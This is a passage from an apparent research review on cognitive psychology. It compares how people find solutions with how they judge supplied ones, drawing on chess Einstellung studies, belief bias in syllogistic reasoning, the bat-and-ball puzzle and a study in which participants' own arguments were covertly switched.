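The eye movements were consistent with the earlier study. Players of both levels who chose the bishop check kept looking at its corner until they answered, but the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away from it. Because players were grouped by the move they chose, this difference could partly be a result of finding the better move, not its cause. But the nine experts said afterwards that they had ruled out the mate before turning to the rest of the board, which suggests that they gave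 up the familiar idea first.

Time spent looking at a square doesn't always mean that a player is stuck on it. Sheridan and Reingold's successful experts often returned to the familiar corner for short looks, and some explained that they were working out how the better move would affect the pieces there.

### The players had to find the shorter mate

The experimenters showed players a position and asked for a move. They did not show them the mate in three and ask whether it worked or was better than the smothered mate, so none of these experiments tested whether a mental set distorts the judgement of a supplied solution. Players who failed did so because they never thought of the mate in three.

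The masters saw one board on which two solutions were possible, but people sometimes cite the studies as if the masters had looked at the better solution and turned it down. The vocabulary makes this an easy mistake. A caption in the article by Bilalić and McLeod describes psychologists presenting masters with "the two-solution board", which a quick reader might take to mean that the masters saw two solutions. A slip in the method section of the 2008 paper adds to the confusion. It says that the players who failed went on to the "2-solution" problem, but the results make clear that they went on to the one-solution problem.

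In the main experiments, the players did make one judgement, that the smothered mate was the shortest win. They were wrong, and a mental set seems to have misled them. But they were judging their own solution, and they misjudged it because they had failed to find a shorter one.

Checking the mate in three would have been a very different task from finding it. The king has two replies to the first queen move, and White mates at once if it goes to f8. If it goes to the corner, the queen moves to h6, and the judge only has to see that no Black move meets both threats. A Candidate Master could surely do that quickly. A proper test of judging would need a harder position and a mix of true and false mates, so that the experimenter could tell a loss of sensitivity from a general reluctance to accept unfamiliar ideas. Researchers have since shown grandmasters moves by the chess program AlphaZero,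 though mainly to find out whether the players could learn from them.

### What the studies hint about judging

A few observations made along the way do involve people reacting to a solution that they had not found themselves.

After the eye-tracking sessions, the experimenters told the players that the short mate had also been available on the earlier board. Bilalić and McLeod write that the players were shocked. One said this was impossible and insisted that it must have been a different problem, because "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

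This protest is a vivid false rejection. The player had just found the short mate on the other board, though, and did not doubt that it was a good mate, but denied having overlooked it. The player was working from memory and was right that the boards differed, since a bishop had moved. The article doesn't mention whether the player still protested after looking at the first position again. One quotation from a group of five shows that an expert can find it hard to believe in an oversight, which might well make somebody slower to accept a correction. It doesn't show that experts misjudge a solution when they have the position in front of them.

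The 2008 researchers showed twelve other experts the two-solution problem with both solutions and asked them what share of players at each level would find the shorter mate. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters. One of them told the researchers to find a harder problem, saying no Master would miss the shorter mate. The actual figures were 50% of International Masters, 18% of Masters and 0% of Candidate Masters.

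The average rating of these twelve players was 2231. On the researchers' fitted curve, a player with that rating has about a 3% chance of finding the short mate. So players who would mostly have missed it apparently found it obvious once somebody showed it to them. This is the best sign in the chess studies that supplying a solution removes the obstacle.

This evidence is still indirect. Nobody asked the twelve whether the short mate was correct, they had good reason to trust the experimenters, and they saw no false mates, which they might have accepted just as readily. They misjudged how hard the mate was to find. They also overestimated how many players would find the best moves in the second experiment, predicting 73% for Candidate Masters when the result was 35%. A judge who makes this mistake could correctly accept a colleague's solution and still undervalue the achievement, or assume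 that any competent colleague would have caught a mistake that most of them would miss.

Sheridan and Reingold asked five strong players to rate the quality of each move in their experiment from 1 (a blunder) to 10 (a very strong move). Three were International Masters rated above 2300 and two were grandmasters rated above 2500. Unlike the players in the main experiments, the raters were given the moves and only had to judge them. They are the only judges in these studies who rated bad moves as well as good ones.

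By the five raters' scores, the 17 experts chose better moves overall than the novices, and two chess programs far stronger than any human gave the same result. Sheridan and Lahaye (2014), in *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect (1)*, describe the bishop check as reasonable but not among the best moves. These findings suggest that the ratings were sensible, but they are weak evidence about mental set. The raters were stronger than most of the players they were scoring, and in the 2008 experiments the strongest players had the least trouble with familiar solutions. The published ratings are also averages over the five raters, so one rater could have preferred the familiar move without its showing. To learn whether judging a solution is easier than finding one, researchers would have to give each task to similar players, which the study's purpose did not require.

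Sheridan and Reingold interviewed the sixteen players who had chosen the bishop check. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices had not ruled out that it led to mate, and one expert admitted having wrongly thought that it did. These players accepted a false claim about a familiar pattern, though a few moves of calculation would have refuted it. A judge who approved a flawed solution because it had the usual form would make the same error. The interviews suggest that experts as well as beginners risk false acceptance, but only two experts made this error, and both were assessing their own idea under an instruction to be quick as well as accurate.

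**Specialists rejected the right plan.** The third experiment of 2008 comes closest to the case people worry about, in which an expert considers a good idea and dismisses it. The researchers gave twelve specialists in one opening three positions from it, with Black to move. The specialists already knew the first two.

In the first position, Black should push a pawn to g5. In the second, a White bishop stands on e2 instead of d3, which makes the push a mistake because White can bring a knight to f3 and win control of the squares around the pawn. All twelve players solved both. In the third, the bishop is still on e2, but the knight is now on b3 and can't reach f3 in time, so the push is right again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, but the fifth and all seven weaker players did not.

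In recordings of the players thinking aloud, most mentioned the push and then rejected it because they thought it led to a bad position. Unlike with the smothered mate, they thought of the right move but misjudged it. They were misled by a familiar objection, that the push fails when the bishop is on e2. A referee who has learned that a certain kind of proof always breaks down at a certain step could make the same kind of mistake.

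There are three reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, no comparison group saw the third position without having just solved the second, so nobody knows how many specialists would have failed anyway. Second, the position was very hard, and some of the failures may have come from miscalculation, since judging it correctly means seeing that a Black knight which retreats to h7 will reach a better square several moves later. Third, the players had thought of the push themselves and could drop it after a brief look, whereas a colleague who proposed it could have pointed to the knight on b3 and asked what had changed.

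The grandmasters who got it right did not trust their first assessment much more than the others did. According to Bilalić and colleagues, they were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they examined the push again more closely and only then noticed what the knight's new position allowed. They had to choose a move, which gave them a reason to reconsider. Someone judging another person's solution often has no such reason. A referee, for example, can reject a correct proof without having to supply a better one.

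## Belief bias: drawing a conclusion compared with judging one

The chess researchers asked players to find moves but never asked a comparable group to judge the same moves. Psychologists who study deductive reasoning have made that comparison, because the same logic problem can be used for both tasks. A participant can read two statements and write down what follows from them, or read the same statements with a conclusion and decide whether it follows. These psychologists were studying the influence of beliefs rather than habitual methods, so their results apply to mental set only by analogy.

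### Valid arguments and believable ones

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Take these two premises:

No addictive things are inexpensive.

Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

If some cigarettes are inexpensive and no inexpensive cigarettes are addictive, then some cigarettes are not addictive. Most people think this conclusion is false, but the argument is valid, since "valid" means only that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

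The same premises don't establish that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows that to be true. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and cheap cigarettes existed but were not addictive, both premises would be true, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette. One possible case like this is enough to make the argument invalid.

Someone who rejects the valid argument and accepts the invalid one because of what they know about cigarettes shows belief bias. In this report's terms, they have made a false rejection and a false acceptance.

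Both examples come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), whose design most later researchers copied. In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four arguments, which covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words that read like newspaper articles, on topics such as police dogs and smoking. The students had to treat everything in the passage as true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

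The second experiment, with 64 students, checked whether the passages or the request to explain each answer had caused the result. One group saw only the premises, one thought aloud, one explained its answers afterwards and one just answered. All four groups showed much the same pattern. In the third experiment, 32 students each judged eight arguments under stricter instructions, which told them twice to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed.

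| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

The percentages are the shares of students who accepted the conclusion. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Across the three experiments, belief raised acceptance by 24 to 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 53 to 84 points for invalid ones, though the difference between valid and invalid arguments fell just short of statistical significance in the third. Students were therefore better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they didn't believe the conclusion.

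The recordings of students thinking aloud suggest one way that belief affects judgment. On about a quarter of the problems, students mentioned at least one premise and then went on to the conclusion. More often they began with the conclusion, and in many cases they never mentioned the premises. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students' answers matched their beliefs 70% of the time if they mentioned only the conclusion, compared with 30% if they worked forward from the premises. These figures don't prove that the order of work made the difference, because people who reason well may also be more inclined to work forward. But if people go wrong because they start from the conclusion, they might do better when they aren't given one.

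### Producing a conclusion instead of judging it

In *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, Markovits and Nantel (1989) gave 186 French-speaking university students one of four questionnaires. Two presented eight complete arguments to judge. The other two gave only the premises, and students had to write what followed or write NONE.

For each task, one questionnaire used familiar content, chosen so that the believable answer was always wrong. For example, "All flowers have petals; roses have petals" does not establish that roses are flowers, because things other than flowers might have petals. The other, neutral questionnaire replaced the familiar item with one that students had no beliefs about, such as "pennes". To separate the effect of belief from other errors in logic, the researchers counted how many of a student's eight answers were the ones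 belief would favour, and counted the equivalent answers on the neutral questionnaires.

| Task | Neutral content | Familiar content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a conclusion | 2.36 (51 students) | 3.05 (43 students) | 0.69 |
| Producing a conclusion | 2.39 (48 students) | 3.89 (44 students) | 1.50 |

Having students draw their own conclusions did not reduce belief bias. Students did about equally well on both tasks when they had no beliefs to mislead them, but familiar content seems to have hurt those drawing conclusions more than those judging them. Markovits and Nantel describe the bias as more pervasive when students drew conclusions, partly because it was statistically significant on five of the eight problems in that task and on only two in the judging task.

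That wording is a little strong. Counting the problems with significant effects is a poor way to compare two tasks, and the direct test of whether belief mattered more in one task was not significant. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the extra effect in production at 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, which is compatible with no extra effect. So the study gives good evidence that producing a conclusion doesn't protect people from belief bias, and weaker evidence that it makes the bias worse.

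On the two problems like the one about roses, students who judged the invalid conclusion accepted it 43% of the time with neutral content and 62% with familiar content. Students who had to produce a conclusion wrote that same invalid one 40% and 74% of the time. But when the valid conclusion was unbelievable, hardly anyone wrote its believable opposite. For example, if all animals love water and cats don't, it follows that cats are not animals. On the two problems of this form, familiar content raised the share of students who produced no firm conclusion from 32% to 46%.

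Markovits and Nantel explain this with two stages. People first derive one or more conclusions from the premises, and then, if they feel unsure, use their beliefs to decide. On this account, belief affects production because people judge a conclusion as part of producing it.

Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found belief bias when people judged conclusions but not when they produced them. They ran two experiments on each task.

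Morley and colleagues also looked at figural bias, the influence of the order in which the premises present their terms. For example, "Some artists are beekeepers; all beekeepers are clowns" supports both "some artists are clowns" and "some clowns are artists", but people strongly prefer the first. The pattern was the reverse of that for belief bias, as figural bias appeared when people produced conclusions but not when they judged them. Morley and colleagues used the two biases as signs of the direction in which people were reasoning. Someone working forward from the premises should be sensitive to their order, and someone working backward from a conclusion should be sensitive to whether it is believable.

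### Why the two studies might disagree

The problems may be part of the reason. Markovits and Nantel's problems each gave one general rule and one further fact, and in half of them no conclusion followed. Someone who has read about petals and roses is likely to think of "Roses are flowers", and the premises don't contradict it. Finding any conclusion from two premises about "some" and "all" takes more effort, and a believable one may not come to mind as easily.

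The measured size of the bias may also depend on the scoring. Markovits and Nantel counted a student who gave no firm answer as showing the bias if a valid but unbelievable conclusion was available, and compared how often this happened with how often it happened on neutral problems. Scoring only the conclusions people wrote down would miss that part of the effect.

Instructions may also matter. Billman's (2011) student thesis, *The Effect of response format on syllogistic reasoning*, found that a persistent reminder that there might be no valid conclusion made people producing conclusions much more likely to give that answer. The reminder also removed a difference between producing and judging conclusions in how strongly people preferred to reason forward. Some of the apparent difference between finding and judging may therefore come from which answers people think they are allowed to give,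 and Luchins's participants had a similar complaint.

The two tasks are also hard to compare for a more basic reason. *Effect of Response Format on Syllogistic Reasoning* points out that most collections of data hold only one conclusion per person for each problem. When people produce their own conclusions, such data can't show whether a person rejected another conclusion, thought it valid but preferred the one they wrote, or never thought of it. A judging task asks directly whether the person accepts a conclusion. Much of the argument about mental set depends on the difference between rejecting a conclusion and never thinking of it.

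Belief bias is well established when people judge conclusions. The evidence is mixed when they produce their own, but it doesn't favour the view that the bias is absent there. Morley and colleagues found no effect of belief on the conclusions people produced, but Markovits and Nantel found one in 1989, as did a 1985 study they cite by Jane Oakhill and Philip Johnson-Laird. The paper by Morley and colleagues doesn't prove on its own that supplying a conclusion creates the bias, nor does the 1989 study prove on its own that judging is safer.

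### When do people stop checking?

The simplest explanation of the 1983 results is selective scrutiny, the idea that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree with it. This fits the first experiment, in which the students accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not they were valid.

This explanation fits the other two experiments less well. In both, students accepted more valid than invalid arguments even when they believed the conclusion (86% against 66%, and 91% against 67%), so logic had some influence. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the share of students who never mentioned a premise fell only from 43% to 38%, a change Evans and colleagues thought was too small to explain the results.

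They preferred two other possibilities. One was that students had trouble with the idea of a conclusion that *must* follow. The premises about cigarettes don't contradict "some addictive things are not cigarettes", so a student might feel free to rely on belief. The other was that the believable conclusions were very believable but the unbelievable ones only mildly implausible, so belief encouraged students to accept conclusions more strongly than it encouraged them to reject them.

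In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) ran five experiments to test whether belief bias arises because people misunderstand logical necessity or because they accept believable conclusions without checking them (selective scrutiny). The first two experiments used only arguments whose premises either guaranteed the conclusion or ruled it out. Under selective scrutiny, belief should still have affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. It didn't, which counts against selective scrutiny and supports the idea that people misunderstand logical necessity. The result also fitted a third account, based on mental models, which the remaining experiments supported.

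A mental model here is a representation of one situation in which the premises are true. Given the premises about cigarettes, a person might first picture some expensive addictive drugs and some cheap cigarettes. In that picture some addictive things are not cigarettes, so the conclusion fits. To see that the argument is invalid, the person must also picture the case described above, where every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people don't build this alternative model if a believable conclusion already fits the first one, but look further if the conclusion is unbelievable.

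In the selective scrutiny account, the judge doesn't examine the argument, whereas in the mental-models account the judge examines it, finds it coherent, and stops too early. The chess players who announced that the smothered mate was the shortest fit the mental-models account more closely, since they had looked for a shorter one before giving up.

The mental-models account has problems too. *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, a doctoral thesis by Trippas (2013), reviews experiments in which people spent longer on believable conclusions than on unbelievable ones. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that says unbelievable conclusions make people think harder. Other evidence suggests that most people build only one model whatever the conclusion. A later theory allows for this by supposing that people look for a single model that fits the conclusion if it is believable, and for one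 that contradicts it if it is unbelievable. They may then work equally hard on both kinds of conclusion. The longer times spent on believable conclusions are a difficulty for this theory as well.

### Accuracy or leniency?

All these theories try to explain why people distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion is unbelievable. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argued that this difference was an artifact of how researchers had measured accuracy. They thought belief bias was a response bias, a change in people's general readiness to say "valid".

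The usual measure of accuracy was the share of valid arguments that people accept minus the share of invalid ones. This difference changes with a judge's leniency even when her ability to tell valid from invalid arguments stays the same. Suppose her sensitivity, d′, stays at 1. With a strict cut-off at 1.0, she accepts 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones, a difference of 34 points. With a lenient cut-off at −1.0, she accepts 98% and 84%, a difference of only 14 points. If people are lenient with believable conclusions, this measure will therefore make them seem to reason badly about them.

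Trippas pools the 1983 data from three experiments and reports that people accepted 89% of valid arguments and 71% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 56% of valid arguments and 10% of invalid ones.

For believable conclusions:

d′ = z(0.89) − z(0.71) = 1.227 − 0.553 = 0.67

For unbelievable conclusions:

d′ = z(0.56) − z(0.10) = 0.151 − (−1.282) = 1.43

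Leniency shifts considerably, with the response criterion c moving from −0.89 to 0.57. But sensitivity still looks about twice as high for unbelievable conclusions, so replacing the subtraction with d′ does not remove the difference.

The difference in d′ between believable and unbelievable conclusions would disappear if the perceived soundness of valid arguments had a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of invalid ones. The formula for d′ assumes that the two standard deviations are equal. Two pairs of acceptance rates aren't enough to test this assumption, because some ratio of standard deviations will always fit them.

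Dube and colleagues therefore asked people to rate their confidence in each verdict. Someone who is sure that an argument is valid would accept it even under a strict standard, while someone who only leans that way would accept it under a looser one. The ratings thus show how one group would answer at several levels of leniency, and researchers can plot the results as a curve, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along the same curve, so in these experiments belief changed how lenient people were but not how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

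Trippas recounts that Karl Klauer and David Kellen reanalysed the same data with a different statistical model and found that belief did affect accuracy. Dube and his co-authors replied with simulations in which Klauer and Kellen's model was more flexible than their own, and they attributed its better fit to that flexibility.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) is the best single summary of the evidence. It combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability did not generally change how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, though it did for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. Kellen and Dube, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors.

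They also found no consistent sign that valid arguments were more variable than invalid ones after allowing for differences between people and between problems. This supports the simple formula for d′, but it removes the easiest way to explain away the gap in the 1983 data. Those students may really have reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions. The gap could also come partly from averaging over people and problems that differ, which can distort these measures.

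Even if sensitivity stays the same, the shift in c has two possible causes, as with the hypothetical judge in the first section. People may demand less of believable arguments, or believable arguments may seem stronger to them. The 2018 paper makes this point and therefore avoids calling the effect a response bias. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate the two causes with a more elaborate version of the model and concluded that people change their standard.

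### Choosing between two arguments

Another way to separate accuracy from leniency is a forced choice, in which people cannot simply accept both arguments. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms side by side and asked which one was valid. The two conclusions were equally believable, so believability could not guide their choice. In one version, described in Trippas's thesis, the two arguments had the same conclusion and differed only in their premises, and 22 students judged 48 such pairs.

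In the first two experiments of the 2014 paper, belief did not affect accuracy. In the third, where people saw only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate when the conclusions were unbelievable. Two more experiments replicated this effect, which depended on people's cognitive ability and on how inclined they were to think analytically.

A possible reason is that seeing two arguments side by side prompts readers to compare the premises directly, which makes the conclusion less important. Readers who see only one set of premises are closer to the position of most judges outside the laboratory, who have a single argument to assess. A referee, for example, has one proof to check, not a correct proof and a faulty proof of the same theorem.

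The type of problem also matters. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The claim that belief affects only leniency is therefore a reasonable summary of the average result, but it does not hold for some people and some tasks. When belief does affect accuracy, studies usually report higher accuracy for conclusions that people disbelieve.

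### What could carry over to a mental set

Believing a conclusion is different from being used to a method. In a syllogism, the conclusion itself seems true or false to the reader. In the jar problems, everybody knows that the target is 20 units, and only the method of reaching it, 23 − 3, is unfamiliar. An experiment on mental set would have to hold the conclusion fixed and vary whether people were used to the steps leading to it, which none of these experiments did.

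Belief is also a better guide to truth than familiarity is. If an argument leads to a false conclusion, either a premise is false or the reasoning is wrong, so it is sensible to be suspicious. The experimenters had to tell people to ignore this by assuming that the premises were true. An unusual method gives much weaker grounds for suspicion, since correct answers can come from methods that the judge has never seen. The size of the belief effect therefore can't be used to estimate the size of any effect of a mental set.

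The comparison between producing and judging doesn't carry over directly to mental set. People can check a supplied conclusion against their beliefs at once, which may explain why Morley and colleagues found belief bias when people judged conclusions. A mental set mainly affects which solutions come to mind, so it would probably interfere most when people have to find a solution themselves.

Figural bias is probably a closer relative of mental set than belief bias is. It affects how people get from premises to a conclusion, leading them to give one correct answer and leave out another that is equally correct. Morley and colleagues found it when people produced conclusions but not when they judged them. If the same holds for mental set, supplying a solution would remove much of the effect. The analogy is loose, because figural bias comes from word order and not from practice. The result is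 also partly a failure to find an effect, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

The tendency to stop checking too early seems more likely to transfer. A person may accept a believable conclusion after finding one model in which it holds, and someone judging a familiar method could easily stop checking in the same way. The solution proceeds as expected and gives a plausible result, so the judge doesn't look for a case in which it fails. The likely error is again to accept a familiar solution that is wrong.

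Of the belief-bias research, the methods transfer best to the study of mental set. A test of mental set in judging should measure accuracy with d′ rather than a simple subtraction. It could also borrow the forced choice by giving judges two solutions that use the same unfamiliar method, only one of them correct. Rejecting the method out of distrust would not help a judge choose between them, and a judge who could not follow the method would have to guess. The syllogism experiments suggest running this test both with the solutions side by side and with one visible at a time, because Trippas and colleagues found an effect in only one of these formats.

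## Experiments in which people are handed an answer

In the syllogism experiments, people judged conclusions they already believed or disbelieved. Other experiments give people an answer they have no prior opinion about and record what they do with it. The simplest of these use a puzzle that most people get wrong and print the correct answer beside it.

### The bat and the ball

The puzzle is to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Shane Frederick made it famous in 2005 with a three-question test of whether people reflect before they answer. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants solved it.

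Andrew Meyer and Frederick returned to the puzzle in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), which covers 59 studies and 72,310 participants. Some of their versions use prices of $110 and $100. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 100, so

x + (x + 100) = 110

and x is 5. Most people say 10. One addition would show them the mistake, because a $10 ball would mean a $110 bat and a total of $120.

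Meyer and Frederick tried several ways of getting people to give up the wrong answer, including telling them that the answer was not 10. This hint raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 23 percentage points over groups that did not get it, and by 16 to 22 points among people who had already answered and could revise. But many participants still failed, and in some studies most did. Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of online participants kept to 10 cents after hearing that it was wrong.

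Another version asked people to consider, before responding, whether the answer could be $5, which is correct, and most still answered $10. The most extreme version stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter the number 5 in the blank. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, 23% did not do so. Meyer added in an online discussion that 80% of these wrong answers were "10", so about 18% of the people told the answer was 5 entered 10 instead.

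That discussion, under the post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, is mostly about whether the 23% means anything. Some commenters pointed out that the respondents were web users who had to get past a survey question to see what they wanted. Others suspected that people took the instruction for a trick, since tests don't normally include the answer. Meyer replied that typing "10" takes more work than copying a 5, because it requires going back to the two prices and subtracting. He agreed that paying for accuracy would probably help, but thought it might also make people more suspicious of the supplied answer.

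Haste doesn't explain all the errors. One commenter quoted a study from the paper in which people were warned to be careful because many get the problem wrong. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the warning lengthened the average response from 22 to 33 seconds, but the share of correct answers fell from 34% to 25%. On another panel, the average time rose from 21 to 37 seconds and the share of correct answers from 43% to 52%. In a face-to-face study, 16 of the 22 Yale undergraduates who made the usual error chose $2 if they were right over a certain $1, which is a good bet only for someone who thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong.

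The suspicion of a trick is harder to dismiss. Respondents who thought the experimenter was testing their gullibility were judging the experimenter, perhaps reasonably, rather than the solution, so I would put little weight on the 23%.

The milder request to consider $5 is more informative because a sceptical person could check the suggestion. A $5 ball means a $105 bat, for a total of $110. Most people still did not answer $5, although one addition would have confirmed it. However, the researchers recorded only the final answer. Some respondents may never have tried $5. Others may have tried it with the misreading described earlier, in which the bat simply costs $100, and found a total of $105. Only people who tried $5 and wrongly dismissed it misjudged a supplied solution, and the final answers do not show how many did.

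### Checking one's own prices and somebody else's

One experiment comes much closer to comparing the two kinds of judgement. Meyer described it in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group had to solve the puzzle for both prices, and most of them gave the same answer. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100.

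Hardly anyone who had received the prices thought so, but three-quarters of the people who had worked out the same two prices themselves said they did.

Both groups had the same numbers and the same question, which takes one subtraction to answer. Carelessness is not a good explanation, provided the groups were similar to begin with. If the people who made the error were simply bad at subtraction, about as many people should have made it in the group that received the prices, but almost nobody there did. Meyer interprets this to mean that a first mistake corrupts the later reasoning that would expose it.

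Another possible explanation is that the people who solved the puzzle had just read that the bat costs $100 more than the ball, so they could say whether the prices differ by $100 without looking at their own numbers. The other group had not read that sentence. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the puzzle and tell one of them that a stranger had proposed $100 and $10. If those participants noticed that the stranger's prices differ by only $90, the trouble would lie in having produced the answer, and if they missed it too, in the wording.

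### Is this a mental set?

The puzzle is not an example of mental set in the narrow sense, because experimenters neither train participants on problems that subtraction solves nor compare them with people who lack the habit of subtracting. The broader definition can be stretched to cover it, since everyone has spent years finding the second price by subtracting the first from the total. Byrd cites evidence from the paper that most people who say 10 cents reach that answer this way.

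Many of Luchins's trained participants saw that their rule failed on the last jar problem, but the people who answer $10 don't notice any failure, since the number looks like a price and the sum was easy. Meyer told the business school that the only way to stop people from giving the intuitive answer was to change the question so that the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible result.

I would call this fixation on an answer and keep "mental set" for fixation on a method. The distinction matters for judging because someone fixed on a method may have no answer and might be glad to receive one, while someone fixed on an answer already has one that competes with whatever a colleague proposes. A mental set can lead to fixation on an answer when the familiar method produces a result that seems good enough. The chess players who announced the smothered mate were fixed on both a method and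 an answer.

### Recognising a method before using it

Five-year-olds learning to add provide evidence that people can judge a solution before they are able to find it themselves. At first, a child adding 2 and 9 usually counts from one to eleven. Children later learn a quicker way, which is to start from the larger number and count on, "nine, ten, eleven". Psychologists call this the min strategy because the child counts only as many steps as the smaller, or minimum, number.

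In *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains* (1994), the psychologists Robert Siegler and Kevin Crowley asked children who did not yet use the min strategy for addition how smart they thought it was. The children rated it as smart as their own habit of counting from one, and smarter than an equally new strategy that does not really add the numbers. Siegler and Crowley conclude that children understand what a good strategy has to achieve before they use it themselves, and that this understanding limits which new strategies they will try.

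Most studies in this field have trouble separating a general distrust of unfamiliar methods from a judgment about whether a method works. This design deals with that problem because the children had never used either of the two new strategies, so a general distrust would have lowered both ratings. To rate the good strategy above the bad one, the children needed some sensitivity to whether a method works.

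It is harder to tell whether familiarity gave the children's own strategy an advantage. The equal ratings seem to show that it did not, but the children could still have had a modest preference for the familiar method. The min strategy gives the same result as counting from one with less counting, so a child who noticed this and had no attachment to the old way might have rated it higher. Alternatively, the children may not have cared about speed. "Smart" is also a vaguer standard than "correct".

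In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's leading chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained only on games it played against itself. The researchers searched the program's internal representations for patterns that lead it towards particular plans. They kept only patterns that helped another AI model to play and contained something they did not find in human games. They then chose positions to illustrate each one.

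In one of these positions, according to Schut and colleagues, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and go on attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A mental set should hurt players here, because the natural plan conflicts with the better one.

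The grandmasters first chose moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then chose again. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' comments showed understanding and appreciation of the plans. They suggest that human players develop prior biases about which ideas matter in a position. If such biases kept the grandmasters from choosing these moves at first, the biases did not stop them from learning the moves after seeing them.

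The study falls well short of measuring judgement, though. It compares each player's earlier and later results, so part of the gain could come from getting used to this type of position. The players also knew that the moves came from a program that plays better than any human, which gave them good reason to look for the point of a strange move. A grandmaster who saw the queen move in a student's analysis might consider it for only ten seconds. Players who later expressed appreciation for a move may also have disliked it at first and changed their minds after seeing the supporting analysis.

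The study also does not provide a false acceptance rate, because the grandmasters, unlike the five-year-olds, did not have to tell a good new method from a bad one. If the researchers had mixed in some odd-looking bad moves and attributed them to AlphaZero as well, the grandmasters might have found reasons to admire those too.

### People who met their own arguments again

The most direct way to compare finding with judging is to have the same person do both with the same solution, but anyone who recognises the solution has already made up their mind about it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used deception to avoid this problem.

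The researchers recruited 237 Americans on Mechanical Turk and gave them five syllogisms, each with one premise left unstated. For each syllogism, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down why. They then saw all five problems again, each with their earlier answer and an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their answer.

The reminder was accurate on four of the problems. On the remaining one, which always came fourth, the researchers presented an answer the participant had not given as the participant's own, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as the stranger's. The false reminder showed the correct answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common mistake if the participant had been right.

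At the end, Trouche and colleagues explained the switch and asked whether people had noticed it. About 53% said yes, but only a third of those could identify which problem had been switched. The researchers excluded everyone who said yes and three people who chose a new answer, which left 108 people.

| The participant's own argument supported | Accepted it as a stranger's | Rejected it | Total |
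|---|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| a wrong answer | 22 | 42 | 64 |

Of the 108 participants, 60 (56%) rejected an argument they had written a few minutes earlier. The group rejected 66% of its bad arguments and 41% of its good ones. The number of participants with the right answer rose from 44 on the first occasion to 68 on the second.

The formulas from the first section apply here. The participants accepted 59% of the good arguments and 34% of the bad ones:

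d′ = z(0.59) − z(0.34) = 0.23 − (−0.40) = 0.63

c = −(0.23 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.09

The judges showed little bias toward leniency or strictness, and their sensitivity (d′) was modest. With groups this small, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. There is no comparable figure for the first occasion because everyone had endorsed the argument by submitting it.

Trouche and colleagues conclude that people check their own reasons lazily and other people's more carefully, particularly when they disagree with the conclusion. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, and Mercier is one of the paper's four authors.

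Half of that conclusion seems well supported, since the 42 people who rejected their own bad arguments had accepted them when they wrote them. The other half of the table is at least as relevant to how people come to reject a correct solution. Of the 44 people who had found the correct answer themselves, 18 rejected it and stayed with a wrong answer they had never given, because it was shown on the screen as theirs.

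A mental set can't easily account for this. Your own argument uses the steps that occur to you, so if familiar reasoning made a solution more convincing, people should have found these arguments unusually persuasive. Instead, they seem to have been influenced more by whose answer they thought it was than by the argument itself. They may have wanted to stay consistent. They may also have given some weight to what they took to be their own earlier judgement, which is reasonable for someone who does better than the average stranger.

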